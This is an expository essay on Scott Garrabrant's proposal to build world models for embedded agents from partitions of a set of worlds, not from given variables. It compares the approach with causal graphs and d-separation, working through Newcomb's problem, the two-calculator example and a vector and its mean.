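# Partitions instead of variables as the basis of world models for embedded agents

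## World models, variables and agents inside the world

A world model formally describes the ways things could be and how the facts in it bear on one another. Forecasters use world models to predict, and decision theorists use them to work out what would follow from each of an agent's options. Most models begin with a list of variables (the weather, the price of wheat, a patient's temperature), and many mark one variable as the agent's decision. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has developed models that begin instead with only a set of possible worlds. Every way of dividing that set counts as a variable, including the division by what the agent chooses.

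This starting point may help to model an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. That depends on whether the model can represent the agent's choice without giving it special status, and on how much structure someone has to add back to the bare set before the model is useful.

### Variables and causal graphs

A world here is one complete way things could be, and S is the set of all the worlds a model allows. A random variable is a function that assigns one value to each world in S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has the example of Suzy, who may throw a rock at a window. One variable is 1 in the worlds where Suzy throws and 0 in the rest, and a second is 1 in the worlds where the window breaks and 0 in the rest.

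The word "random" is slightly misleading, since the function itself is not random. The uncertainty comes from a probability distribution, which gives each world a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The probability that a variable takes some value is the total weight of the worlds in which it does. On infinite sets the function must also be measurable, a technical condition that *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) includes in its definition. On a finite set where every subset counts as an event, every function is measurable.

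A causal graph represents each variable as a node and draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller adds a variable that carries the influence of X on Y, X is no longer a direct cause of Y, even though nothing in the world has changed.

The same encyclopedia entry describes a gas grill, and three of its variables make a small graph:

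Gas level → Flame ← Igniter

The gas level runs from 0 to 3, the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise, and the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter. If one person sets the gas and another independently operates the igniter, a cook who learns that someone pressed the igniter learns nothing about the gas. But if the cook can already see that there is no flame, the cook can infer that the gas is off. Two unrelated causes become related for anyone who knows their common effect. In a chain X → Y → Z, by contrast, X and Z are normally related but become unrelated once someone knows Y.

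The general rule behind both cases is d-separation, which Verma and Pearl introduced in 1988 and which is still the standard criterion; *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) restates it in nearly the original terms. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable in the middle of the path is a collider if the arrows on both sides of it point into it, as they do at Flame. A set C of variables blocks the path if either of two things holds:

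- the path has a non-collider that belongs to C;
- the path has a collider such that neither it nor anything downstream of it belongs to C.

C d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. In the grill, the empty set d-separates the gas level from the igniter, but the set containing only Flame does not.

A distribution fits a graph when the probability of any full assignment of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. It is a theorem that C d-separates X from Y exactly when X and Y are independent given C in every distribution that fits the graph. The arrows therefore imply facts about independence, and a statistician can sometimes infer the arrows from those facts. If X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y, and each depends on Y whether or not the other is given, then X → Y ← Z is the only three-node graph that accounts for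 the data. This assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no independence is a numerical coincidence. The pattern typical of a chain is less informative, because three different graphs produce it.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Formal models of decision-making usually treat the agent as separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is in effect a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei plays well by finding good inputs. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it.

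Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, formalizes the example of Alexei. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every program that would have produced the record so far, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic because agent and environment are made of different stuff and interact only through fixed channels.

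Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, living inside the environment she is trying to improve. They describe an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. They warn that these four features overlap heavily. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it has parts to work on.

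For Emmy the idea of choosing is itself obscure. Her action is one more fact about the world, and she will take only one action, so it is unclear what she compares it with. Demski and Garrabrant make the difficulty concrete with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose an agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. It then gives taking the $5 a probability of zero. If it works out the value of taking the $5 in the ordinary way, by conditional probability, it has to divide by that zero:

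P(payoff | takes $5) = P(payoff and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

Alexei never has this problem, because a function has a value for every input, even unused ones. A little uncertainty makes Emmy's fraction well defined, but the answer can still be unreasonable. For example, an agent that always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, will expect going right to turn out badly, because in its model only a broken agent does so.

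An embedded agent is also too small to hold an exact model of the world, which would have to include an exact model of the agent, and so of the agent's own model. Textbook Bayesian reasoning starts with a full set of candidate worlds and discards those that the evidence rules out, but an embedded agent cannot store even one candidate in full detail.

A world larger than the agent may also contain things that resemble the agent or think about it. The AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) gives chess as a mild example, since a player's move depends on a guess about the reply, and the reply depends on the move. A harder case is that of exact copies, such as two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences. One of them might reasonably regard its decision as controlling both robots or only its own body, depending on where it draws the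 boundary around itself.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case for an agent that something else can predict, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual version, in which an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and the opaque box holds the million if the forecast was one-boxing and nothing if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

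| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. The forecast has already been made and the money is either there or not, so by the argument from dominance the agent should take both boxes. This argument holds under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its effects.

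Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. Evidential decision theory uses probabilities conditional on the act, which give an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so it recommends one-boxing. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and the dispute continues.

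The prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure. Whatever the other does, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, yet each player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate too. Such cases are less exotic for an embedded agent than they look, because they require only that some other part of the world behaves like the agent or models it well. A reliable predictor also makes two of the table's four cells rare, although the table's layout suggests that row and column vary freely.

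### Partitions of a set of four worlds

The four cells can serve as a complete set of worlds, numbered along the rows. In world 0 the agent takes one box and the forecast was one-boxing, and in world 1 the agent takes one box and the forecast was two-boxing. In worlds 2 and 3 the agent takes both boxes, and the forecast was one-boxing in world 2 and two-boxing in world 3.

A partition of S is a division of S into non-empty parts that do not overlap and together cover S. Equivalently, it is a question that has exactly one answer in each world, with one part for each answer. Four worlds have 15 partitions, among them these:

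| Partition | Question |
|---|---|
| {0,1}, {2,3} | Does the agent take one box or two? |
| {0,2}, {1,3} | What was the forecast? |
| {0,3}, {1,2} | Was the forecast right? |
| {1}, {0,2,3} | Does the agent leave with nothing? |
| {0}, {1}, {2,3} | One box or two, and if one, was there money in it? |
| {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | How much exactly does the agent get? |
| {0,1,2,3} | Any question with the same answer in every world |

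The other eight partitions have the same shapes as those in the table. Four partitions set one world apart from the other three, three split the worlds into pairs, and six keep one pair together and separate the rest. The two extremes at the bottom of the table bring the total to 15. The number of partitions grows quickly, to 52 for five worlds and 115,975 for ten.

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) defines a partition X as finer than a partition Y, and Y as coarser than X, if any two worlds that share a part of X also share a part of Y. Anyone who knows which part of X a world is in can then work out which part of Y it is in. The exact payoff is finer than every other partition in the table because it distinguishes all four worlds, and the one-part partition at the bottom is coarser than all the rest. In many pairs, neither partition is finer than the other.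 The agent's choice and the forecast are one such pair, because neither determines the other. Garrabrant writes X ≥ Y when X is finer, which reverses the more common convention, reasoning that a finer partition has more power to distinguish worlds.

The common refinement of several partitions is the partition obtained by answering all their questions together. Two worlds share a part of it only if they share a part of every partition in the collection. Combining "one box or two?" with "does the agent leave with nothing?" gives {0}, {1}, {2,3}. Combining the choice with the forecast gives the finest partition, since those two answers together identify the world. Conversely, a coarse-graining is a partition seen as a less detailed description of the worlds, or of some finer partition. For example, "does the agent leave with nothing?" is a coarse-graining of the exact payoff.

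*Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald's introduction for philosophers, lists the conditions that an interpretation of a causal model must meet. Two of them are that a variable's values exclude one another and that together they cover all the possibilities. Grouping the worlds by the value of such a variable therefore gives a partition. A conventional model of Newcomb's problem would consist of two or three of the 15 partitions, with arrows between them.

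### From embedded agency to factored spaces

Demski and Garrabrant first set out the problems of embedded agency in a series of online posts in late 2018, then in a paper in February 2019. The paper surveys obstacles and does not propose a formalism.

Garrabrant's first formal framework in this line of work, Cartesian frames, appeared on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of it to philosophers. A Cartesian frame is a table like the one for Newcomb's problem, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns and a world in each cell. The framework is still built on an agent's ability to choose freely among options.

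Finite factored sets followed on 23 May 2021, with a full paper that September. They treat a set of worlds as a product of independent coordinates, and their definitions don't involve an agent. The paper focuses on inferring the order of events in time, as an alternative to Judea Pearl's graphical methods, and covers embedded agency only in its closing discussion of applications. Embedded agency was still Garrabrant's motive, however. In the talk that introduced the idea, *Finite Factored Sets*, he said his main strategy was to develop a theory of embedded agents, in the hope of learning how to align advanced AI.

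*Counterfactability*, a short essay, returned to decisions. It is about which events allow a definite answer to the question "what if this had happened?" GreaterWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Finite Factored Sets*, dates the essay to 7 November 2022. In December 2024 Garrabrant and five co-authors recast the mathematics as factored space models. They study causation between levels of description, such as the temperature of a gas and the energies of its particles, and say they would like to apply the models to interpreting neural networks.

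## Is a variable anything more than the partition it makes?

Grouping the worlds by a variable's value makes a partition, and Garrabrant holds that the variable is nothing more than that partition. He called this view "variable non-realism" when he took questions after the 2021 talk. In GreaterWrong's transcript, he explains that a variable has no reality beyond its information content, but he calls variables "super important" in the same answer. He denies that two variables with the same information content can differ in some further way that a world model ought to record. In the AXRP interview, he suggested that this is the biggest philosophical difference between his framework and Pearl's, though he said he finds the disagreement hard to pin down.

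### From a function to a partition

The "information content" of a variable f is the partition it makes of the worlds in S. Two worlds are equivalent, and belong to the same part, if f gives them the same value. The partition therefore has one part for each value that f takes on S, but it doesn't record what those values are.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, one variable might be the number of boxes the agent takes, which is 1 in worlds 0 and 1, and 2 in worlds 2 and 3. Another might be the amount the agent takes from the transparent box, which is $0 in worlds 0 and 1, and $1,000 in worlds 2 and 3. Without their values, both variables are the same partition, {0,1}, {2,3}.

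A partition X also gives a function, which sends each world s to the part that contains it. Garrabrant writes this part as [s]_X. The parts themselves serve as the function's values, so converting a variable to a partition and back loses the original values' names, their order, any arithmetic on them, and any value that a modeller listed but no world takes.

Two functions make the same partition exactly when each can be computed from the other. If f and g make the same partition, each part has its own value of f and its own value of g, so a table pairing these values gives g from f and f from g. Conversely, if g can be computed from f, then worlds that agree on f agree on g, so f's partition is at least as fine as g's. If f can also be computed from g, each partition is at least as fine as the other, so they are identical. *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* (Li and Chong, 2007) states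 the result as a one-to-one correspondence between the values of the two variables.

Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit make the same partition, because each can be calculated from the other (F = 1.8C + 32). "Is it above freezing?" makes a coarser partition, because the temperature determines the answer, but many temperatures give the same answer.

The match has to be exact, though. Suppose two thermometers round to the nearest whole degree, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. At 20.3°C, 20.8°C and 21.2°C, the Celsius thermometer reads 20, 21 and 21, while the Fahrenheit one reads 69, 69 and 70. A reading of 69°F therefore doesn't determine the Celsius reading, and a reading of 21°C doesn't determine the Fahrenheit one. The thermometers make different partitions, and neither is finer than the other.

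Information content in this sense also differs from the amount of information. Entropy, the usual measure of amount, is one bit for any variable with two equally likely values. If the four worlds of Newcomb's problem are equally likely, the choice and the forecast each have one bit of entropy, but they divide the worlds differently, and knowing one gives no information about the other.

### Exact copies

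Garrabrant's main argument for the position concerns copies. Start with a causal graph in which X causes Y, and add a variable X′ that always has the same value as X. A modeller can draw the result in at least two ways:

X′ ← X → Y

X ← X′ → Y

In a graph, one variable comes before another if a path along the arrows leads from the first to the second. X therefore comes before Y only in the upper graph, and X′ comes before Y only in the lower one. But X and X′ never differ, so any data that fit one graph fit the other equally well. The data would not rule out arrows to Y from both variables either, so whoever draws the graph has to choose where the arrows start.

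If variables are partitions, X and X′ are the same variable, because they make the same partition, and so they have the same relation to Y. The question of whether Y depends on X or on X′ then has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a heater responds to the temperature in Celsius or in Fahrenheit.

The step of erasing values is unnecessary in this argument, because if X and X′ have the same value in every world, they are already the same function by the ordinary mathematical definition. A causal graph adds nodes, so a modeller can attach one function to two nodes and then give the nodes different arrows. Garrabrant rejects a difference between nodes that corresponds to no difference in the functions.

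A defender of graphs can reasonably answer that arrows describe interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. If someone forces X′ to a new value, leaves X alone, and Y changes, then Y depends on X′. Garrabrant allows for this in a footnote, saying that Pearl's early methods lack tools for variables that largely determine one another, at least without data from interventions. The answer works when X and X′ are two physical things that happen to match, but not when they are Celsius and Fahrenheit, because nobody can change one without changing the other, and a careful modeller would put only one of them in the graph.

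### Two calculators

Garrabrant's example is a pair of calculators. He granted in the AXRP interview that one is not really a deterministic function of the other, but said that relative to a high-level model it more or less is.

Suppose that calculators A and B add up the same bill, and that a clerk who looks only at A writes in a ledger whether the total is over $100. With the readings reduced to "over" and "under", and a clerk who never misreads, there are four conceivable worlds:

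| World | Calculator A | Calculator B | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | over | over | over |
| b | over | under | over |
| c | under | over | under |
| d | under | under | under |

A high-level model might contain only a and d, the worlds in which the calculators agree. A, B and the ledger then all make the partition {a}, {d}, so the model cannot represent which calculator the clerk relies on.

The objection is that the question clearly has an answer, because the calculators are different mechanisms. If someone drops A in the sink, the ledger will go wrong while B keeps working. Garrabrant's view allows the reply that anyone who takes this possibility seriously should include worlds b and c in S. A's partition is then {a,b}, {c,d} and B's is {a,c}, {b,d}. The ledger makes the same partition as A, so A's reading determines the ledger entry and B's does not. The partitions therefore show that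 the two calculators are different variables, without using nodes or arrows.

The reply works, but it requires S to contain worlds b and c even if the calculators have agreed every time anyone has used them, so past readings cannot be the reason for including those worlds. The modeller includes them because the calculators have separate batteries and circuits, so one could fail without the other. This is a causal judgement, much the same one that leads a user of causal graphs to draw two nodes.

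The same difficulty recurs with the ledger. In the four-world model the ledger is an exact copy of A, so the model cannot distinguish the clerk copying the calculator from the calculator copying the clerk. To distinguish the two cases, the modeller needs worlds in which the clerk misreads, which brings the total to eight. Each further two-state mechanism that might fail separately doubles the number again.

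Arithmetic causes a different problem. If the items on the bill are fixed and both calculators work, only one total is possible. A and B each show that total in every world, so both are the one-part partition, which carries no information. To represent someone who has not yet worked out the total, S must include worlds in which the sum comes out wrong, and these are not possible worlds in the usual sense. Under variable non-realism, a great deal depends on which worlds belong in S, which is itself a large question.

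The reply partly assumes the interventions it was supposed to do without. An intervention involves the claim that a certain combination of values is possible and the claim that a certain change leads to one particular world. Suppose someone in world a makes calculator A read "under". The result might be world c, where B still reads "over", or world d, where B has changed as well. The four worlds show that both outcomes are possible but give no reason to prefer either.

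Garrabrant makes the same distinction in the interview. Two partitions can be compatible in the sense that every part of one overlaps every part of the other. To make the stronger claim that changing one leaves the other unchanged, he needs a factorization, which describes each world as a list of values that can be changed separately. The reply about calculators therefore relies on a prior opinion about which things can vary separately, which a set of worlds cannot supply by itself, but it does not require a whole theory of interventions.

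The strength of the copies argument therefore depends on how detailed S is. If S is very detailed, no two machines are exact copies, and the argument applies only to cases like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which defenders of graphs can easily concede. If S is coarse, the two calculators are one variable, because the modeller has left out everything that distinguishes them. Garrabrant is interested in coarse models because nobody analyses a system in full detail, and an embedded agent is too small to do so. But an agent with such a model cannot ask what would happen if only one of the copies failed.

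Newcomb's problem works the same way. The choice and the forecast are two partitions if the predictor can be wrong. If it cannot, S no longer contains worlds 1 and 2, and the two partitions become one, {0}, {3}. Garrabrant told AXRP that with a perfect predictor, he would say that one "variable-ish thing" goes into both filling the boxes and choosing.

### Information, subject matters and questions

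The idea that information is what a partition captures is much older than Garrabrant's work. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with a measure of the amount of information. In *The lattice theory of information* (1953), motivated by communication problems with several simultaneous sources, he defined information itself. The actual information in a source, he wrote, is whatever it has in common with every source obtainable from it by reversible encoding. In modern terms, this is a class of variables that can all be computed from one another, and on a finite set of worlds each such class corresponds to a partition.

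Li and Chong explain the point with a message that A sends to B in English and B passes on to C in German. If the translation is faithful, C receives the same information in a different form. This example supports only half of Garrabrant's thesis. The two messages contain the same information, but they still differ, since B had to receive one before sending the other. Shannon defines information by what stays constant and sets such differences aside, but this does not commit him to the view that they are unreal. Garrabrant adds that a world model needs nothing beyond the information.

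Shannon also ordered pieces of information, placing one above another if the second can be computed from the first. Garrabrant uses ≥ in the same direction. Shannon's joint information is the common refinement of two partitions X and Y. He also defined their common information, the finest partition coarser than both, which represents what a person who knew only X and a person who knew only Y would both know. Two worlds are in the same part of this partition if a chain of worlds connects them, with each world sharing a part of X or a part of Y with the next.

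Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is right 99 times in 100. The mutual information between the choice and the forecast, the usual statistical measure of what they share, is then about 0.92 bits. But their common information is zero, because the choice links world 0 to world 1 and world 2 to world 3, and the forecast links world 0 to world 2, which connects all four worlds. If the predictor were perfect, the common information would be the whole of the choice. A near-perfect copy of a variable is therefore no closer to being the same partition than a poor copy is.

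Modern versions of Shannon's definition differ on whether probability matters. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024), which reviews the theory with full proofs, requires only that each variable be computable from the other with probability one. Li and Chong's definition ignores probability, as Garrabrant's partitions do. The difference matters for an agent who is certain to take the $10 bill. If worlds of probability zero don't count, the agent's choice is equivalent to a constant and contains no information. If partitions divide the worlds regardless of probability, the choice still has two parts, and taking the $5 remains in the model as an option. The expected value of taking the $5 is still 0/0, but a theory of choice has both options to consider.

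Philosophers reached partitions by asking what it means for a statement to be about something. David Lewis (1997), in *Relevant implication*, first published in 1988, begins with the 17th century as a subject matter, which can be thought of as a function that picks out each world's 17th century. Two worlds are exactly alike with respect to it if their 17th centuries are intrinsic duplicates, or if neither world has one. This relation is an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into parts, and Lewis proposed to treat the relation itself as the subject matter. He went from a function to a partition by the same step as Garrabrant. A statement is entirely about the 17th century if it has the same truth value in any two worlds that are alike in that respect, which means that the partition of worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false is coarser than the subject matter.

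A subject matter of this kind is also a question. *Subject Matter*, a later discussion of Lewis's account, gives the example of the number of stars, which puts the worlds without stars in one part, the worlds with one star in another, and so on. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed the same idea as a theory of what questions in natural language mean, and their lecture notes are titled *Partitioning Logical Space* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 1990). According to the summary in *Question meaning = resolution conditions*, such theories treat two worlds as equivalent for a question when its true and complete answer is the same in both.

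Comparing partitions as finer or coarser then gives a logic of questions, in which one question entails another when its partition is finer. In *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically*, Shan and ten Cate give the example that "Who is going to the party?" entails "Is John going to the party?", because a complete answer to the first always answers the second. With three invited guests, the first question's partition has eight parts and the second's has two.

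Some questions are hard to treat as partitions. "Where can I buy a newspaper?" may have several good answers in the same world, and a person who asks it usually wants only one. In rival theories, a question's meaning is therefore a set of answers, which may overlap. This problem matters to linguists but doesn't affect world models, because a variable by definition has exactly one value in each world.

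A more relevant worry is that all questions whose answers are the same in every world make the same partition. If S contains only possible worlds, "Is seven prime?" and "What is two plus two?" count as one question, although they are about different things. The total of the bill raised the same problem. Representing uncertainty about arithmetic with partitions requires adding impossible worlds to S. Anyone who refuses to add them has to accept that partitions are an incomplete account of what a question is about.

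### Functions or partitions

Even people sympathetic to Garrabrant's framework have doubted that partitions are the best way to write it down. Ramana Kumar, who was checking the results in the proof assistant HOL, said during the 2021 talk that the partitions are perhaps not important in themselves. According to GreaterWrong's transcript, he suggested treating each one as a function from S to an arbitrary set of labels, which amounts to measuring a variable in each world.

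A function keeps the values that its partition discards, and a decision-maker needs them. In Newcomb's problem, the partition by exact payoff does not record that world 2 pays the most, and nobody can calculate an expected payoff from it alone. Garrabrant could reply that the amounts belong to the agent's preferences, which the modeller has to specify anyway. But then the partition shows only which differences matter to the agent, and the modeller has to add how much they matter.

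For most other purposes the choice makes little difference. Garrabrant described a partition to AXRP as the information content of a function, ignoring where the function goes and looking only at where it comes from. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that describes objects through the maps between them, can do this by treating two functions out of S as equivalent if a one-to-one relabelling of the values that occur turns one into the other. Functions treated this way are partitions again, by the earlier argument about computing each function from the other.

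Garrabrant says he has worked out much of the category-theoretic version and expects it to be neater in places. He published in the language of sets mostly for practical reasons. He trusts his taste in category theory less, and when he worked in it, he kept changing the definitions and did not finish. The set-based version also has almost no prerequisites, so a reader who knows what a set is can follow most of the proofs.

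His remaining reason was a surprising fact from combinatorics, the field of his doctorate. The sequence that counts the factorizations of a set with n elements was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which holds some 300,000 others. Garrabrant took this as objective evidence that he had found something new, and kept the presentation that made the novelty easiest to see. He has offered to talk to anyone who wants to restate the theory in terms of categories.

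## The case against starting from a given list of variables

Someone could agree that variables are only partitions and still begin with a short list of them, as users of causal graphs do. The introduction to Garrabrant's paper on temporal inference argues for beginning with all of them instead. The argument has four premises:

1. A list of variables already contains substantive information about the world.
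2. A reasoner should be able to question that information and revise it.
3. The neutral starting point is every variable definable on the set of worlds.
4. Many of those variables are functions of one another, and causal graphs handle such variables badly.

Garrabrant concludes that inference needs a formalism other than graphs. People disagree about whether to start from every variable and how poorly graphs work if one does, but few dispute that a list of variables is informative or that a reasoner should be free to revise it.

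### What a list assumes

Pearl's method for inferring causes, from the second chapter of his book *Causality*, starts with a list of variables and their joint probabilities and works out which causal relationships between the variables could have produced those probabilities. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of the 2021 talk, Garrabrant calls this "kind of cheating", because choosing the variables is already much of the work of inferring causes.

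The paper's example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from a wrong division of the situation into causally relevant variables. Suppose the doctor records two different rashes, one from an allergy and one from an infection, as the single symptom "rash". Any correlation between rash and fever then mixes two relationships, and seeing more patients will not separate them.

In Newcomb's problem, the causal structure an analyst infers can depend on which variables are listed. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. An analyst who lists the choice and the forecast finds that they are strongly correlated, and has to explain the correlation with an arrow or a common cause. If a second analyst lists the choice and whether the forecast was right, those variables are independent, so the second analyst draws no arrow. Both lists distinguish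 the same four worlds, and both analysts assign those worlds the same probabilities.

However, a modeller who discards a given list of variables loses information if the list's assumptions are correct. Garrabrant acknowledged in the talk that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order in time where factored sets cannot, and he attributed this to the extra assumptions in the list.

### Choosing variables and keeping the graphs

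Philosophers and statisticians who work with graphs have long accepted that the choice of variables matters. In *The problem of variable choice*, James Woodward (2016) notes that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions about the same system, and defends criteria for choosing among them. For instance, a variable should be a well-defined target for intervention, and changing it should have unambiguous effects.

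Total cholesterol fails this test in an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). It is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol. One raises the risk of heart disease and the other, in the example, lowers it. Raising the total by ten units has no definite effect on that risk, because the effect depends on which kind increased. Spirtes returned to the general problem in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2009).

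Even a variable that is not a sum can be ambiguous in this way. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* describes a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, in which the water has settled at a constant depth. Someone could fix the depth by cutting down the side so that the tub overflows, and the flow through the drain would then depend on the depth. They could also fix it by sealing the tub when it is full, and the flow through the drain would still equal the flow from the tap. The paper's remedy is to state both which variable an intervention sets and which equation it replaces. It still uses a graph, with nodes for equations as well as variables.

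Machine learning researchers have tried to learn the variables instead of taking them as given. The inputs might be the pixels of an image, and the causal variables the positions of the objects in it, which are complicated functions of the pixels. In 2021, *Toward Causal Representation Learning*, by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, set out a programme for learning causal variables from raw data. Rohin Shah was therefore too sweeping, even for 2021, when he wrote in an *Alignment Newsletter* summary of Garrabrant's work that deep learning finds its own features while existing models of causal inference assume that the features are given.

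The programme is difficult because many sets of variables can fit the same data. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can recover independent underlying factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Researchers therefore add information, such as the results of interventions or data from several environments. The theorem concerns continuous variables, so it does not apply directly to Garrabrant's finite sets, but it is still a reason to be cautious about his hope of inferring time from statistical data alone.

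All this work allows the list of variables to be revised, but the revision happens outside the graph. A scientist or a learning algorithm chooses some variables, draws a graph, and starts again if the results are poor. This is a reasonable way to do science, and it shows that variables can be revisable without starting from all of them. It suits an embedded agent less well, because there is no scientist outside the agent to replace its list.

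### Every variable at once

Garrabrant's alternative starts with a finite set of worlds and a probability distribution on it. The talk describes one way to reach this starting point from an ordinary causal problem, which is to treat every combination of the given variables' values as a world and then forget which variables the worlds came from. Every partition of the resulting set is a candidate variable.

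This is neutral about how to group the worlds, but much still depends on which worlds are in the set, as with the two calculators. If the doctor's notes record only "rash" or "no rash", no partition separates the two types of rash. If the doctor also kept photographs, the partition by type exists and the doctor may discover it later.

Going through the partitions one by one is also impractical, because twenty yes-or-no symptoms give more than a million worlds and vastly more partitions.

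Such a collection causes a worse problem for graphs. Pearl's method begins by joining two variables with an edge unless some set of the other variables makes them independent. The four worlds in Newcomb's problem have 15 partitions, and one of these, the exact payoff, determines all the others. Once the payoff is known, the others are constants, and constants are independent of everything, so the method draws no edge between any two of the others.

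The only possible edges left are those between the exact payoff and each other partition. Any two of the choice, the forecast and the forecast's accuracy identify the world, and so determine the payoff. When the method compares the payoff with another partition, it can always condition on at least two of these three, so it removes these edges too. The resulting graph has no edges, which implies that all 15 variables are independent, even though the choice and the forecast agree 99 times in 100.

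### A vector and its mean

A defender of graphs can answer that nobody would put all 15 partitions in one graph. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that three variables are enough to cause trouble. X is a vector, a list of numbers (X₁, …, Xₙ). Y is the mean of those numbers, and Z = Y + N, where N is independent random noise. For example, X could be the temperatures of several rooms, Y their average, and Z the reading of an imprecise gauge that responds to the average. Three facts follow:

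- Z is independent of X given Y, because the separate temperatures give no information about the gauge beyond what the average gives.
- Z is independent of Y given X, because X already settles Y.
- Z is not independent of X and Y taken together.

The intersection axiom rules out this combination. In the form needed here, it states that if Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X, then Z is independent of X and Y together. The axiom holds for probabilities whenever every combination of values has a positive probability. It can fail here because some combinations are impossible, such as temperatures of 2 and 4 with an average of 5.

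d-separation, however, obeys the axiom in every graph. Suppose that a graph correctly shows Z as dependent on X and Y together. Then some path from Z to X or Y has no collider, since a collider blocks a path when nothing is known. Follow this path from Z and stop at whichever of X and Y comes first. If it is X, the path so far contains neither Y nor a collider, so knowing Y does not block it, and the graph fails to show that Z is independent of X given Y. If it is Y, the graph fails in the same way to show that Z is independent of Y given X. The argument allows any number of other nodes, so adding more does not help.

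The simplest graphs each get one of the three facts wrong:

| Graph | Z independent of X given Y | Z independent of Y given X | Z dependent on X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | yes | no | yes |
| Y ← X → Z | no | yes | yes |
| X → Y, with Z unconnected | yes | yes | no |

The top graph is the natural one. It satisfies the Markov condition, which means that every d-separation in it is a real independence. It violates the converse, faithfulness, which requires every real independence to appear as a d-separation. The graph can still be used to make predictions, but inferring it from data usually relies on faithfulness. Pearl's method removes the edge between Z and Y because they are independent given X, then removes the edge between Z and X because they are independent given Y. The result is the bottom graph, in which no edge connects the gauge to either temperature.

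This explains Garrabrant's remark in the AXRP interview that some of Pearl's theory allows deterministic variables, but that inferring causes from statistics is "much worse" with such variables. Not every deterministic relation causes this problem. If two bits are independent biased coins and a third records whether they differ, the ordinary rule for colliders correctly draws arrows from the coins to the third bit, although Shah describes this as a kind of case that graphs struggle with. The rule does assume that there are no hidden common causes, an assumption that the factored-set version of the inference does not need.

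Another possible defence is that exact determinism is rare outside mathematics. Daniel Filan made a similar point when he interviewed Garrabrant, saying that an agent's guesses about the world can be wrong. If Y is a slightly inaccurate measurement of the average, every combination of values can become possible, and the top graph can then be faithful. But if the typical error in Y is a hundredth of the size of the noise in Z, the correlation between Y and Z given X is about 0.01, and a statistician would need tens of thousands of observations to detect it reliably. With fewer, Pearl's method is likely to make the same mistake.

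### Separation with deterministic nodes

Pearl's later framework, structural causal models, can represent a mean. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and a variable without the noise term, such as a mean, is determined by its causes. But Verma and Pearl pointed out in *Causal Networks*, the 1988 paper that introduced d-separation, that a graph with deterministic nodes implies more independences than d-separation finds.

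Dan Geiger, Verma and Pearl's remedy is D-separation, with a capital D. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter 2013, first published in 1998) defines it as follows. A set K functionally determines a node if the node belongs to K, or if the node is deterministic and K functionally determines all its direct causes. A collider blocks a path under the same condition as in d-separation. Any other node on the path, including either end, blocks it if K functionally determines that node.

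By this definition, D-separation covers the vector and its mean, although Garrabrant and colleagues write that it does not. In the graph X → Y → Z, with Y deterministic, X functionally determines Y. Since Y is one end of the path from Y to Z, X blocks that path. Y blocks the path from X to Z in the usual way, and when nothing is known, both paths are open. Ordinary d-separation could not represent these three facts together. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* traces the rule about ends to the original 1990 definition.

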